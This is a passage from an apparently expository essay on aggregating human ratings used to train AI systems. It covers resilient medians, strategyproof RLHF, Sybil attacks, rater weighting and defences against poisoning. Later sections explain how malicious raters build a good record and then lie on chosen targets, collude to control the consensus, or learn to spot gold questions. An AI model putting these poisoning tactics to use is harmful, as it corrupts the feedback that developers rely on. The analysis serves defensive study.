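A contribution can also be a vector, such as a model update, or a whole probability distribution. In November 2026, Bonnet-Weill, Tacchi-Bénard and Zaupa (2026), in *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces*, extended Lipschitz resilience to any space in which one can measure distances. They give contributor i a weight λᵢ, with all weights adding up to 1. A rule is resilient if replacing some of the inputs moves the result by at most L times the combined weight of the contributors concerned. For vectors, their regularised median is the point y that minimises

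‖y − x₀‖²/L + λ₁‖y − x₁‖ + … + λₙ‖y − xₙ‖

where x₀ is an anchor that the organiser chooses in advance, in place of zero.

The proof compares the results before and after some inputs change. Let d be the distance between the two results and w the combined weight of the changed inputs. Each result minimises its own version of the formula, and because of the squared term, the value of that version is at least d²/L higher at the other result. Adding these two inequalities cancels the terms for contributors whose inputs stayed the same. By the triangle inequality, the terms for the changed inputs add up to at most 2wd. So 2d²/L ≤ 2wd, which gives d ≤ Lw.

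Such a rule therefore cannot be exact. Even if every input changes, w is only 1, so all possible results lie within a distance L of each other. If all contributors submit the same point outside that region, the result cannot be that point. The result also cannot always shift by the same amount as the scores when everyone adds the same large constant to them. The 50% ceiling on breakdown points applies to rules whose results do shift by that amount. A resilient rule lacks that property, so the ceiling does not apply to it, and it never breaks down, even when every contributor is hostile. In the 2024 version, each vote has a weight of 1 regardless of the number of votes, so the range of possible results, from −nL to nL, widens as raters join, which is why enough raters can remove its bias.

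Bonnet-Weill and colleagues also prove that a single contributor can move Wasserstein barycentres, the usual kinds of average for probability distributions, arbitrarily far. Common smoothing techniques do not prevent this. The recommendation platform Tournesol and others already use the capped rules.

### When raters gain by lying

A cap limits the damage from a false vote but doesn't ensure that raters do best by reporting honestly. A rule is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others do. The median of single scores is strategyproof. A rater who wants a higher result already has a score above the median, so raising it changes nothing and lowering it can't raise the median. The regularised median of a single item is strategyproof for the same reason. Whether Mehestan as a whole is strategyproof remains an open question.

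The property is easy to lose with more than one dimension. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues cite a proof about the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs. The proof shows that, for any number k, there are cases in which one participant can bring the result k times closer to what they want by lying.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analysed this strategic behaviour in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their model, each of k raters has a reward that is linear in known features of an answer, with personal weights θᵢ. Each rater receives a fixed set of n comparisons and may answer them as though their weights were different. Raters care about how the trained system behaves, and the developer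 wants to maximise the raters' average reward.

Examples show that two existing methods for learning from diverse raters are not strategyproof. Suppose answer a has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has (3/4, 0). Rater 1 cares only about the first feature and rater 2 only about the second. Answer a is worth 1/2 to each rater, for a total of 1, while b is worth 3/4 to rater 1 and nothing to rater 2, for a total of 3/4. A system that maximises total reward therefore picks a. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature by reporting weights of (1, −1), the reported totals become 1/2 for a and 3/4 for b. The system then picks b, so rater 1 gains 1/4 and rater 2 loses 1/2.

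In a more extreme example, one rater claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, and average reward falls from near its maximum to near zero. The example relies on the honest raters having weak preferences, with weights k − 1 times smaller than the largest the model allows, while the liar reports the largest.

Preventing all such lies can greatly reduce the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, however much data it has. The proof treats RLHF as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. Under that theorem, if three or more outcomes can win, a voting rule is strategyproof only if one fixed voter always decides. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to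 the others, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The second choice gives a total reward of 9.9, but a rule that follows one rater gives about 1. Choosing the deciding rater at random does not help, because every favourite is worth almost nothing to the other nine.

The theorem no longer applies if each decision is between only two answers. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) analyse that case, also with linear rewards, in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They prove that a separate vote on each question is strategyproof, because a vote records only which answer a rater prefers, so raters can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer it. A random dictatorship, which answers each question as a randomly drawn rater would, is also strategyproof. Its worst-case loss has no limit, since it can follow the mild preference of a large majority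 against the intense preference of a few. However, the loss was limited on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, so the worst case may be rare.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof if raters make no random errors and the training questions have the same distribution as those the system later faces. Real raters do make random errors, which makes manipulation possible again. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an honest rater with a mild preference for A might choose it 60% of the time. That rater can make the preference look certain by choosing A every time.

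### The pessimistic median

To escape their own lower bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption. The system must be able to raise or lower each feature of its answers, on average, without affecting the others. It could then be briefer without becoming less polite, for instance. Their method, the pessimistic median of maximum likelihood estimates, works as follows:

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately, by maximum likelihood on that rater's own comparisons.
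2. Around each estimate, draw a region that very probably contains the weights the rater reported. Its width is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features.
3. Take the median of the raters' weights feature by feature, for every combination of values in these regions. This produces a set of possible medians.
4. Score each possible policy by its expected reward under the least favourable median in the set.
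5. Choose the policy with the highest such score.

If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, honesty would always be a best response. Because the features are independent, the best policy raises every feature with a positive median weight as far as possible and lowers every feature with a negative one, so only the sign of each median matters. Suppose three raters give brevity weights of +2, +0.5 and −1. The median is +0.5, so the system writes briefly. If the third rater reported −100 instead, the median would still be +0.5, but the mean would fall from +0.5 to −32.5.

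With limited data, estimation errors can push a median across zero, and a rater may gain a little by exploiting this. The proof limits the gain to roughly κ√(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons each rater judges and κ measures how badly the rater's comparisons cover the policies the system might adopt. Halving the limit takes four times as many comparisons per rater.

The loss in average reward is at most roughly √(d/k) + κ*·k√(d/n), where d is the number of features, k is the number of raters, n is the number of comparisons each rater judges, and κ* is the corresponding measure for the best policy alone. Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second. If the number of raters doubles, each must judge four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant, for eight times as many in total. The first term is small only when there are many more raters than features,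 and modern reward models have thousands of features.

That first term also depends on the median approaching the mean as raters join, which may not happen when preferences are lopsided. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of +0.1 and 40% give it −1, the median is +0.1 and the mean is −0.34. With this split, the median stays at the majority's mildly positive weight however many raters join.

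The method requires a record of who made each comparison and enough comparisons from each person to fit a separate model. Ordinary preference datasets seldom provide that many. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives a weaker guarantee. Its method treats raters as groups that each want their favourite answer to be as probable as possible. It limits what these groups can gain by misreporting once they have all adjusted their strategies to each other.

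### One person with many accounts

All these guarantees apply to each account, not each person, so they don't prevent a Sybil attack, in which someone uses many false identities. With L = 0.1, one account can move an item by 0.1, but a person with 1,000 accounts may be able to move it by 100. The pessimistic median is also vulnerable. If the rater who dislikes brevity opens two more accounts, the weights become +2, +0.5, −1, −1 and −1, and the median falls from +0.5 to −1. Strategyproofness does not rule this out, because its definition assumes that everyone else's answers stay fixed while one rater lies.

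False accounts can be very cheap to create. Allouah and colleagues cite a report that Facebook removed 15 billion of them in two years.

A smaller L reduces the influence of each false account and each honest rater by the same proportion, so it does not solve the problem. In the ten-rater example, nine hostile accounts outnumber the eight honest raters and put B ahead at any value of L.

The cap does set a minimum price for an attack. Moving an item by a distance Δ takes at least Δ/L accounts, so if each account costs c, the attack costs at least cΔ/L. At $5 an account and L = 0.1, that is $50 per point. A developer who hires annotators under contract has already made identities costly, but if feedback comes from thumbs-up buttons and anyone can open an account for free, the attack costs nothing.

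Allouah and colleagues also extend their guarantee to unequal voting rights, so the organiser can give some accounts more weight than others. In the regularised median, a vote with weight w moves the result by at most wL. An account with a verified identity could have a weight of 1, and an unverified one a weight of 0.01. But 10,000 unverified accounts would together have the weight of 100 verified ones, so the organiser would also have to limit the combined weight of all unverified accounts.

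## Statistical theory of weighting raters by their record

An organiser who knows how reliable each rater is can do better than count them all equally. For scores, suppose each rater i reports the true value plus an independent error with mean zero and variance σᵢ². If the weights add up to 1, the weighted average has variance

w₁²σ₁² + … + wₙ²σₙ²

The variance of the weighted average is at its minimum when moving a little weight from one rater to another doesn't change it, which requires wᵢσᵢ² to be the same for every rater. The best weights are therefore proportional to 1/σᵢ², the inverse of each rater's error variance. If three raters' errors have standard deviations of 1, 2 and 2, equal weights give a variance of (1 + 4 + 4)/9 = 1, the same as the first rater alone. Weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 reduce it to 0.67.

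For votes the best weights come from Bayes' rule. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the better answer, and rater i picks the better one with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. A vote for A then multiplies the odds in favour of A by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each vote should have the weight

wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

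which is the log-odds of the rater being right. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions.

Three raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 show the difference. A majority vote is right when at least two of them are right, which has probability

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.79

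The log-odds weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker raters can't outweigh the first even when they agree, so the weighted vote always follows the first rater and is right 90% of the time. Overruling the first rater would take six raters with an accuracy of 0.6, all voting the same way.

A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their votes count for the opposite answer. When raters' accuracies are known, the best rule puts no upper limit on a rater's weight. A rater with an accuracy of 0.99 counts as much as eleven with an accuracy of 0.6, and one who is never wrong has infinite weight. Overestimating a rater's accuracy is therefore especially harmful near the top of the scale.

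### What equal weights cost

Raters can also differ in how strongly their scores respond to quality. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, model this for X's crowdsourced fact-checking system. After removing a rater's general harshness and political leaning, they write the remaining score as

dᵢ = ρᵢβ + εᵢ

where β is the quality of the item, ρᵢ is the rater's sensitivity to quality, and the noise εᵢ has the same variance σ² for everyone. Dividing dᵢ by ρᵢ gives an unbiased estimate of β with variance σ²/ρᵢ², so inverse-variance weighting applies again. Compared with those weights, equal weights inflate the variance by a factor of

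1 + (standard deviation of ρ / mean of ρ)²

If half the raters have a sensitivity of 1.5 and the other half 0.5, the factor is 1.25, so an organiser who uses equal weights needs 25% more raters for the same precision. The factor is 2 if half the raters ignore quality and the rest are equally sensitive to it, and 10 if only one in ten responds to quality.

This formula assumes that the organiser knows every sensitivity and has removed the other influences exactly, so it gives an upper bound on the gain from weighting. In practice, a natural estimate of σᵢ² is a model's error in predicting the rater's scores, but this error is zero for a rater who gives everything the same score. Goyal and colleagues point out that inverse-variance weights would reward such raters, as well as pure partisans.

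### Gold questions and Cooke's classical model

The obvious way to measure quality is to count how many gold questions a rater gets right. A more elaborate method comes from expert judgement, a field in which specialists estimate unknown quantities such as the effects of melting ice sheets. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out the procedure, known as the classical model:

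1. Each expert answers N gold questions by giving three numbers: a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).
2. The organiser finds the shares s₁ to s₄ of true answers that fell into each interval and computes 2N × [s₁ log(s₁/p₁) + … + s₄ log(s₄/p₄)]. This is zero when the shares match the stated probabilities exactly.
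3. The calibration score is the chance that an expert whose probabilities were correct would show a mismatch at least this large. The organiser reads it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.
4. The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with a broad background distribution, averaged over the questions.
5. The weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off. The organiser chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the highest score on the gold questions.

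The cut-off is there for a reason. With it, experts maximise their expected weight in the long run only by stating their true beliefs.

Calibration affects the weights far more than information does. Suppose that, out of ten true answers, one falls below an expert's range, four fall in each of the two middle intervals, and one falls above the range. That expert's calibration score is 0.83. An overconfident expert with three answers below, two in each middle interval and three above scores 0.0018, about 460 times less. Halving the width of the ranges only roughly doubles the information score, so the overconfident expert can't make up the difference by giving narrower ranges.

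*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) tested whether such weights help on new questions, using 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 gold questions. It set the weights using 80% of each study's questions, scored the combined forecast on the remaining 20%, and averaged over all such splits. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, and the typical ratio of their combined scores was 1.63. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) had found the same in 26 of 33 studies.

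The gain came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, performance weights had worse calibration than equal weights, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54, but in the earlier analysis they were about twice as informative. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 49 studies with five measures of accuracy, and performance weights did better on four of them. Instead of holding questions back, it set weights with one measure and evaluated them with another.

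Older tests gave mixed results. One by Clemen, which left out one question at a time, found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance. Colson and Cooke object that leaving out questions this way biases the test, and illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8, the other 0.2, and the coin lands on each side equally often, so both deserve equal weight. Removing one tail makes the first expert's forecasts fit the remaining tosses four times as well as the second's. The combined forecast, which is then tested on the removed tail, gives tails a probability of only 0.32.

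The objection is sound, although Cooke devised the classical model and is an author of all three favourable analyses. A further test supports the premise that skill differs. Cooke and colleagues randomly swapped answers among the experts in each panel, 1,000 times per study. If differences in performance were due to luck, the real panels should perform like the scrambled ones. In 42 of 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration was above the median of its scrambled versions. They estimate that luck alone may explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

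The weights were unstable, changing with the questions the organiser held back. In an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 gold questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 splits, and for seven of those eight the weight ranged from 0 to 1.

The main gain in these studies has no direct counterpart when raters choose between two chatbot answers, because those raters don't state ranges. The studies are more useful as evidence for the narrower point that people who do well on some questions in a field tend to do well on others.

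### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Gold questions cost money and, for many preference tasks, don't exist. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate the raters' accuracy and the right answers from each other. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), their original problem was to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers. In its simplest form, which *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) calls the one-coin model, each rater has a single accuracy. The algorithm is:

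1. Take a first guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the share of their votes that match the current answers.
3. Use these accuracies and Bayes' rule to compute the probability that A is better in each comparison.
4. Return to step 2, now counting a vote for A as right to the degree that A is probably better. Stop when the numbers settle.

The table shows five raters' votes on six comparisons.

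| Comparison | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Majority | Probability of A after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | B | A | A | 98% |
| 2 | B | B | A | B | B | B | 2% |
| 3 | A | A | B | A | B | A | 93% |
| 4 | B | B | B | A | B | B | 2% |
| 5 | A | A | A | A | B | A | 98% |
| 6 | A | A | B | B | B | B | 76% |

Raters 1 and 2 match the majority in five of six comparisons, so their estimated accuracy is 5/6 and their odds of being right are 5 to 1. The other three match it in four of six, which gives odds of 2 to 1. In comparison 6, the odds for A are therefore (5 × 5)/(2 × 2 × 2) = 25/8, or a probability of 76%, so the algorithm favors A even though the raters voted three to two against it.

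In the second round, the estimated accuracy of raters 1 and 2 rises to 93%, that of the others falls to between 53% and 55%, and the probability of A in comparison 6 reaches 99%. If the rounds continue, the first two raters end at 100% and the other three at exactly 50%, which gives them no weight. Six comparisons are very little evidence for such extreme estimates. Raters 1 and 2 may be excellent, or one may have copied from the other. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, note that an estimate that reaches 0 or 1 stays there in later rounds, so they keep every estimate slightly away from 0 and 1.

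The full model replaces each rater's single accuracy with a table of how often the rater gives each answer for each true answer. If A is always the answer on the left, the table can show that a rater tends to pick the left one. Huang and colleagues use a version with ties in their method for training language models, so it can also recognise raters who avoid choosing between the answers. The algorithm only finds a local optimum, so its starting point can matter. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) computes the starting point from statistics of the raters' agreement, and reports better results than with random starting points.

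### When agreement reveals quality

It may seem odd that votes alone can show who is right. The one-coin model makes the reason fairly simple. Define a rater's skill as sᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who guesses. Let cᵢⱼ be the share of comparisons on which raters i and j agree, minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, cᵢⱼ = sᵢsⱼ. With three raters, the unknown skills of the second and third cancel out:

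s₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃

The rater with an accuracy of 0.9 agrees with each of the two raters with accuracies of 0.6 on 58% of comparisons, and those two agree with each other on 52%. These rates give c₁₂ = c₁₃ = 0.16 and c₂₃ = 0.04, so s₁² = 0.64 and s₁ = 0.8. This recovers the first rater's accuracy of 0.9 without using any known correct answers.

The raters must have enough comparisons in common for this to work. Data from two raters alone determine only the product of their skills. Weak raters need many shared comparisons. The standard error of c₂₃ is about 1/√m for m shared comparisons, so a value of 0.04 is two standard errors from zero only when m reaches 2,500. Using more than three raters helps, but typical datasets are missing many answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* says one weakness of the original method is that nobody had shown whether the model has a unique solution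 when many answers are missing.

Errors must also be independent. Suppose raters 2 and 3, each with an accuracy of 60%, always give the same vote because one copies the other or both choose the longer answer. Then c₂₃ = 1, while c₁₂ and c₁₃ are still 0.16. The formula now gives raters 2 and 3 an estimated accuracy of 100% and rater 1, whose real accuracy is 90%, only 58%. Independence is probably the most serious condition for preference data, because raters share tastes.

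The last condition determines the sign of s₁. The formula gives only s₁², so s₁ could be 0.8 or −0.8. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would produce exactly the same pattern of agreement if every right answer were reversed, so no amount of data can distinguish the two solutions. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual assumptions for choosing between them: that every rater, the average rater, or one particular rater is at least as good as chance. Gao and Zhou choose the solution in which the average accuracy is above one half.

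That choice fails badly when most raters are usually wrong. Suppose three raters have an accuracy of 0.9, while seven have misread the instructions and independently pick the better answer only 30% of the time. The average accuracy is 0.48, so the algorithm chooses the mirror-image solution, which puts the good raters' accuracy at 0.1 and the others' at 0.7. A plain majority vote, with ties broken at random, would be right 43% of the time. With long records, the weighted vote would be right less than 2% of the time, because its weights would be nearly optimal in size but have the wrong signs. A few gold questions would reveal the error, even if they were too few to rank the raters.

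Careless raters are much easier to handle than misguided ones. If 100 of 10,000 raters are always right and the rest toss coins, a majority vote errs about 16% of the time, and with fewer experts its error rate soon approaches 50%. Gao and Zhou prove that in such crowds the Dawid–Skene method can identify the experts and has an error rate that shrinks exponentially as the number of experts grows, provided there are enough items.

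They also give an example in which the majority vote is better. Half the raters have an accuracy of 0.8 on a common type of item and guess on a rare type, and the other half do the reverse. The algorithm uses a single accuracy per rater, which mostly reflects the common items, so it gives more weight to the raters who are guessing on the rare ones. A plain majority vote works for both types because the guesses largely cancel out. A developer who weights people by their record on everyday questions could make the same mistake with specialised ones.

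### Why estimated weights can lose to equal weights

Even when all these conditions hold, a short record gives a noisy estimate of a rater's quality. Suppose every rater is 75% accurate and answers 20 gold questions. Most will get between 11 and 19 right. A rater with 19 right gets about 15 times the log-odds weight of one with 11, although both are equally good. Among equally good raters, random differences in weight multiply the variance by 1 plus the squared relative spread of the weights, so by the efficiency formula, weighting them this way is worse than weighting them equally.

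Economists have known for decades that a simple average of several forecasts often beats a combination with weights estimated to be optimal, which they call the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) attributes the finding to Stock and Watson in 2004, and cites a later explanation by Smith and Wallis that estimating the weights adds more error than it removes when the best weights are nearly equal. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes evidence that estimated weights can be further from the true optimum than equal weights. It also mentions structural breaks, where weights learned in one period no longer suit the next. Raters who move to a new kind of task pose the same problem. *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites bounds showing that the possible gain from optimal weights is often too small to make up for estimation error.

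*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) offers a different explanation for why weighted combinations sometimes fail to beat the simple average. It shows that the usual way of producing combinations leaves tests of forecast accuracy with little power to detect an improvement over the simple average. On this account, some weighted combinations were more accurate, but the tests did not detect it. More efficient estimation avoids this problem where it is feasible.

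Weighting helps when real differences in skill are large compared with the error in measuring them, so its success in expert judgement is consistent with the puzzle. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Competing economic forecasts are often much closer in quality.

### Shrinking weights towards equality

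An organiser can use shrinkage as a compromise between equal weights and raw estimates. It moves each estimated weight part of the way towards the average, and further when the rater's record is short.

Suppose raters' true sensitivities average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The real variance is 0.04 and the error variance 0.09, so only 0.04/0.13, or 31%, of the variation in the estimates is real. Shrinkage keeps that share of each difference from 1, which turns an estimate of 1.5 into 1.15. With many raters, the extra variance compared with perfectly known weights is:

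| Record | Equal weights | Raw estimates | Shrunken estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (error 0.3) | 4.0% | 8.7% | 2.7% |
| Four times as long (error 0.15) | 4.0% | 2.2% | 1.4% |

Raw estimates do worse than equal weights with the short record and better with the longer one. Shrunken estimates do best in both cases. The gains are small because these raters don't differ much.

For votes, Berend and Kontorovich derive the shrunken weight from Bayes' rule. If a rater has answered k out of m past questions correctly, it is

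log((α + k) / (β + m − k))

where α and β describe the population of raters, as though everyone started with α right answers and β wrong ones. With α = 7 and β = 3, a new rater gets a weight of log(7/3) = 0.85. Three right answers out of three raise it to 1.20, and three wrong ones lower it to 0.15. The raw log-odds would be plus or minus infinity after either record.

Berend and Kontorovich compared such weights in simulations with five experts. When they drew the experts' accuracies at random between 0 and 1, raw log-odds weights outperformed a gentler rule, which weights each expert by estimated accuracy minus one half, only after about 60 past answers per expert. The Bayesian weights outperformed both throughout, but they were calculated using the true distribution of accuracies. In a second simulation, which used the accuracies least favourable to the gentler rule, raw log-odds weights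 outperformed the other rules after about 13 answers.

Goyal and colleagues shrink each rater's estimated sensitivity ρᵢ toward 1 by adding a penalty proportional to (ρᵢ − 1)². A rater with no history gets a sensitivity of exactly 1, the same as under equal weights, and the estimate can move far from 1 only when the rater has a longer record.

The organiser still has to decide how much to shrink. The right amount depends on how much raters really differ, which also has to be estimated. A common solution is to set aside part of the data and choose the amount that works best on it. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) did this for economic forecasts with several kinds of shrinkage. Its own adaptive method did better on short-range forecasts, but no method was clearly best at longer ranges, even on the validation data used for tuning.

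## Theory and simulations of raters who manipulate their quality estimates

Performance weighting gives raters a reason to manipulate their quality estimates. A rater who wants to sway a result can earn a high weight first and use it later to do so, while one who only wants influence or pay can learn what raises their quality estimate. The formulas for optimal weights account for neither strategy because they treat each rater's accuracy as fixed.

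Raters can manipulate their quality estimates by judging almost all items honestly and lying only on a few targets. If the organiser scores raters by agreement, a coordinated group can shift the consensus. If the organiser uses gold questions, raters may learn to recognise them.

### A good record spent on a few targets

Suppose a rater judges 200 comparisons, is 95% accurate on 190 of them, and deliberately picks the worse answer on the other 10. Their measured accuracy is 0.95 × 190/200, or 90%. Log-odds weighting gives them a weight of 2.20, 2.6 times the 0.85 it gives an honest rater who is 70% accurate.

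On the ten targets, an honest rater with an accuracy of 0.7 adds a net 0.4 votes to the right answer on average, since 70% of their votes support it and 30% oppose it. One liar therefore cancels 2.5 honest raters under equal weights and 6.5 under log-odds weights. The liar could target 52 of the 200 comparisons before their weight fell to that of the honest rater. The organiser has measured the liar's average accuracy correctly but cannot infer their accuracy on the targets from it.

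In *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) simulated this behaviour by adding malicious raters to two real datasets. People had judged whether two product listings described the same item in one dataset, and whether tweets were positive in the other. When the malicious raters simply gave wrong answers, the Dawid–Skene algorithm was among the most resistant of the eight methods tested, but its accuracy collapsed once 40% to 50% of raters were malicious.

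When malicious raters lied only on targeted items, which made up a fifth of the product questions and a tenth of the tweets, Dawid–Skene and a related Bayesian method kept their high overall accuracy but lost the most accuracy on the targets. Overall accuracy even tended to rise as more malicious raters joined, because they answered everything else truthfully.

The methods that held up best on the targets were a majority vote that penalizes suspicious raters and a neural network that doesn't explicitly estimate anyone's reliability. Liars became easier for Dawid–Skene to detect once they spread their effort over enough targets. The product data, which had three answers per question, were more vulnerable than the tweet data, which had 20.

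### A group that sets the standard

Organisers without known answers usually judge raters by their agreement with others, so a group that controls the consensus on enough items also controls the quality estimates. Suppose an honest rater with an accuracy of 90% judges 100 comparisons. On 60 of them, the consensus is right. On the other 40, three coordinated accounts outvote two honest raters and make the worse answer the consensus. The honest rater matches the consensus on

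0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58

comparisons. A member of the group who judges the same 100, and is just as accurate on the first 60, matches it on 0.9 × 60 + 40 = 94. Their log-odds weights are 0.32 and 2.75, so the group member counts 8.5 times as much. Further rounds of Dawid–Skene can widen the gap, because these weights help to determine the next estimate of the right answers.

Raters may follow the consensus without meaning any harm. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, model raters who report the probability that one answer is better and want to maximize their weight over time. They prove that iterative Dawid–Skene-type methods reward such raters for siding with the majority. As a result, the platform's excess error relative to always following the best single rater grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

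A plain median's excess error grows at the same rate, even when every rater is honest. The median never shifts weight toward the best rater, so it adds a little excess error in every round.

### Gold questions that raters can recognise

Gold questions prevent raters as a group from shifting the standard they are judged by, but only while raters can't tell them apart from ordinary questions. Checco, Bates and Demartini show in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that colluding workers can identify gold questions by pooling information, because the gold set is small. The method still works against various forms of randomised and automatically generated gold questions.

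A rater who recognises all 20 gold questions in a batch could answer them correctly and toss a coin for the rest, so that their ordinary votes contain no information. Even under the cautious Bayesian weighting of Berend and Kontorovich, with the same starting values as before, this rater would receive a weight of log((7 + 20)/3) = 2.20, the same as a rater known to be 90% accurate.

When Checco and colleagues tested their system with data from a commercial platform, workers spent more time on the flagged questions but didn't neglect the others, and overall quality rose. The experiment shows that gold questions can become recognisable, but it doesn't establish how much harm this causes.

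Replacing gold questions more often makes them harder for raters to recognise. But *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) observes that preference comparisons typically have no true label. Suitable gold questions are therefore scarce. The organiser can limit them to comparisons with an obvious winner, but raters may recognise them for that reason.

### Weights inside a median

One response is to keep the weights but replace the weighted mean with a weighted median. To find it, sort the scores and add up the raters' weights from the bottom until they reach half the total. In the ten-rater example, let each honest rater have a weight of 1 and vary the weight of the two hostile raters at −10:

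| Weight of each hostile rater | Their share of total weight | Weighted mean | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 20% | −1.2 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 43% | −3.7 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 50% | −4.5 | −4.65 |

If the quality estimates correctly identify the hostile pair, even the weighted mean puts A ahead. If each of the pair has gained a weight of 3, the weighted mean is worse than the unweighted mean, but the weighted median is still 0.75. The weighted median fails once the pair holds half the total weight, even though they are only two of the ten raters.

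The breakdown point of this hybrid rule therefore depends on hostile raters' share of the total weight rather than their share of the people, so the median protects against extreme scores but not against mistakes in the weights. If each hostile rater has r times the weight of an honest one, the weighted median breaks down when hostile raters make up 1/(1 + r) of all raters. This threshold is 28% for the liars above with 2.6 times the usual weight, and under 11% for the group with 8.5 times the usual weight.

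### Poisoning truth discovery

Computer scientists use the name truth discovery for methods that estimate numerical answers and raters' reliability together, much as Dawid–Skene does for votes. A standard one, called CRH, alternates between two steps. It takes a weighted average of the scores for each item, then gives each rater the weight

w = log(squared distances of all raters from the averages / squared distances of this rater)

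and repeats until the numbers settle.

*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who adds malicious raters to a crowdsourcing system to shift the results for target items as far as possible. Honest raters outnumber malicious ones on every target. Malicious scores must lie within the range of the honest ones, so simple outlier checks don't catch them. In the harshest version, the attacker knows the aggregation rule and every honest score. In a milder version, the attacker sees only some of the honest scores on the targets.

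The simulations used three datasets:

| Dataset | Raters | Items | Scores | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 500 | 4,000 | 50,000 | 400 |
| Emotion in texts, from −100 to 100 | 38 | 700 | 7,000 | 60 |
| Weather forecasts | 152 | 7,568 | 936,989 | 100 |

With 10% malicious raters, the average squared shift on the emotion data was 93.69, or a typical shift of nearly 10 points on a 200-point scale. Four malicious raters had joined the 38 honest ones, and each targeted text had one malicious score and ten honest ones. If all eleven scores had equal weight, the malicious score would have to differ from the average of the honest scores by over 100 points to shift the result that far.

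The attack worked because it also manipulated the weights. The malicious raters gave ordinary scores to targets where they could gain little, and so looked reliable. At 20% contamination, they tended to have higher weights than the honest raters. The error grew with the share of malicious raters, whereas random scores in the same range did little harm. Attackers who saw fewer honest scores did less damage, so hiding individual ratings from other raters helps.

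Fang and colleagues tested two defences. The first, the median of weighted averages, sorts an item's raters by score, divides them into groups, takes the weighted average within each group, and then takes the median of these averages. With the ten raters in five groups of two, the averages are −10, 0.75, 0.95, 1.05 and 1.25, and the median is 0.95. The median would be the same if the two hostile raters had weights of 3 or 300 each, because they are in the same group and the median counts each group once. This avoids part of the weighted median's problem, although malicious scores closer to the honest ones can spread across several groups.

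The other defence leaves out each rater in turn, measures how much the results change, and then removes the most influential raters. It did better in the simulations, but the organiser had to know that an attack was under way and how many raters were malicious. If there is no attack, it removes influential honest raters. Both defences reduced the damage substantially, but neither was reliable when many raters were malicious. With 30% malicious raters in the weather data, the median of weighted averages still had a squared error of 14.57, a typical shift of nearly four degrees.

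### Caps on weights and fading records

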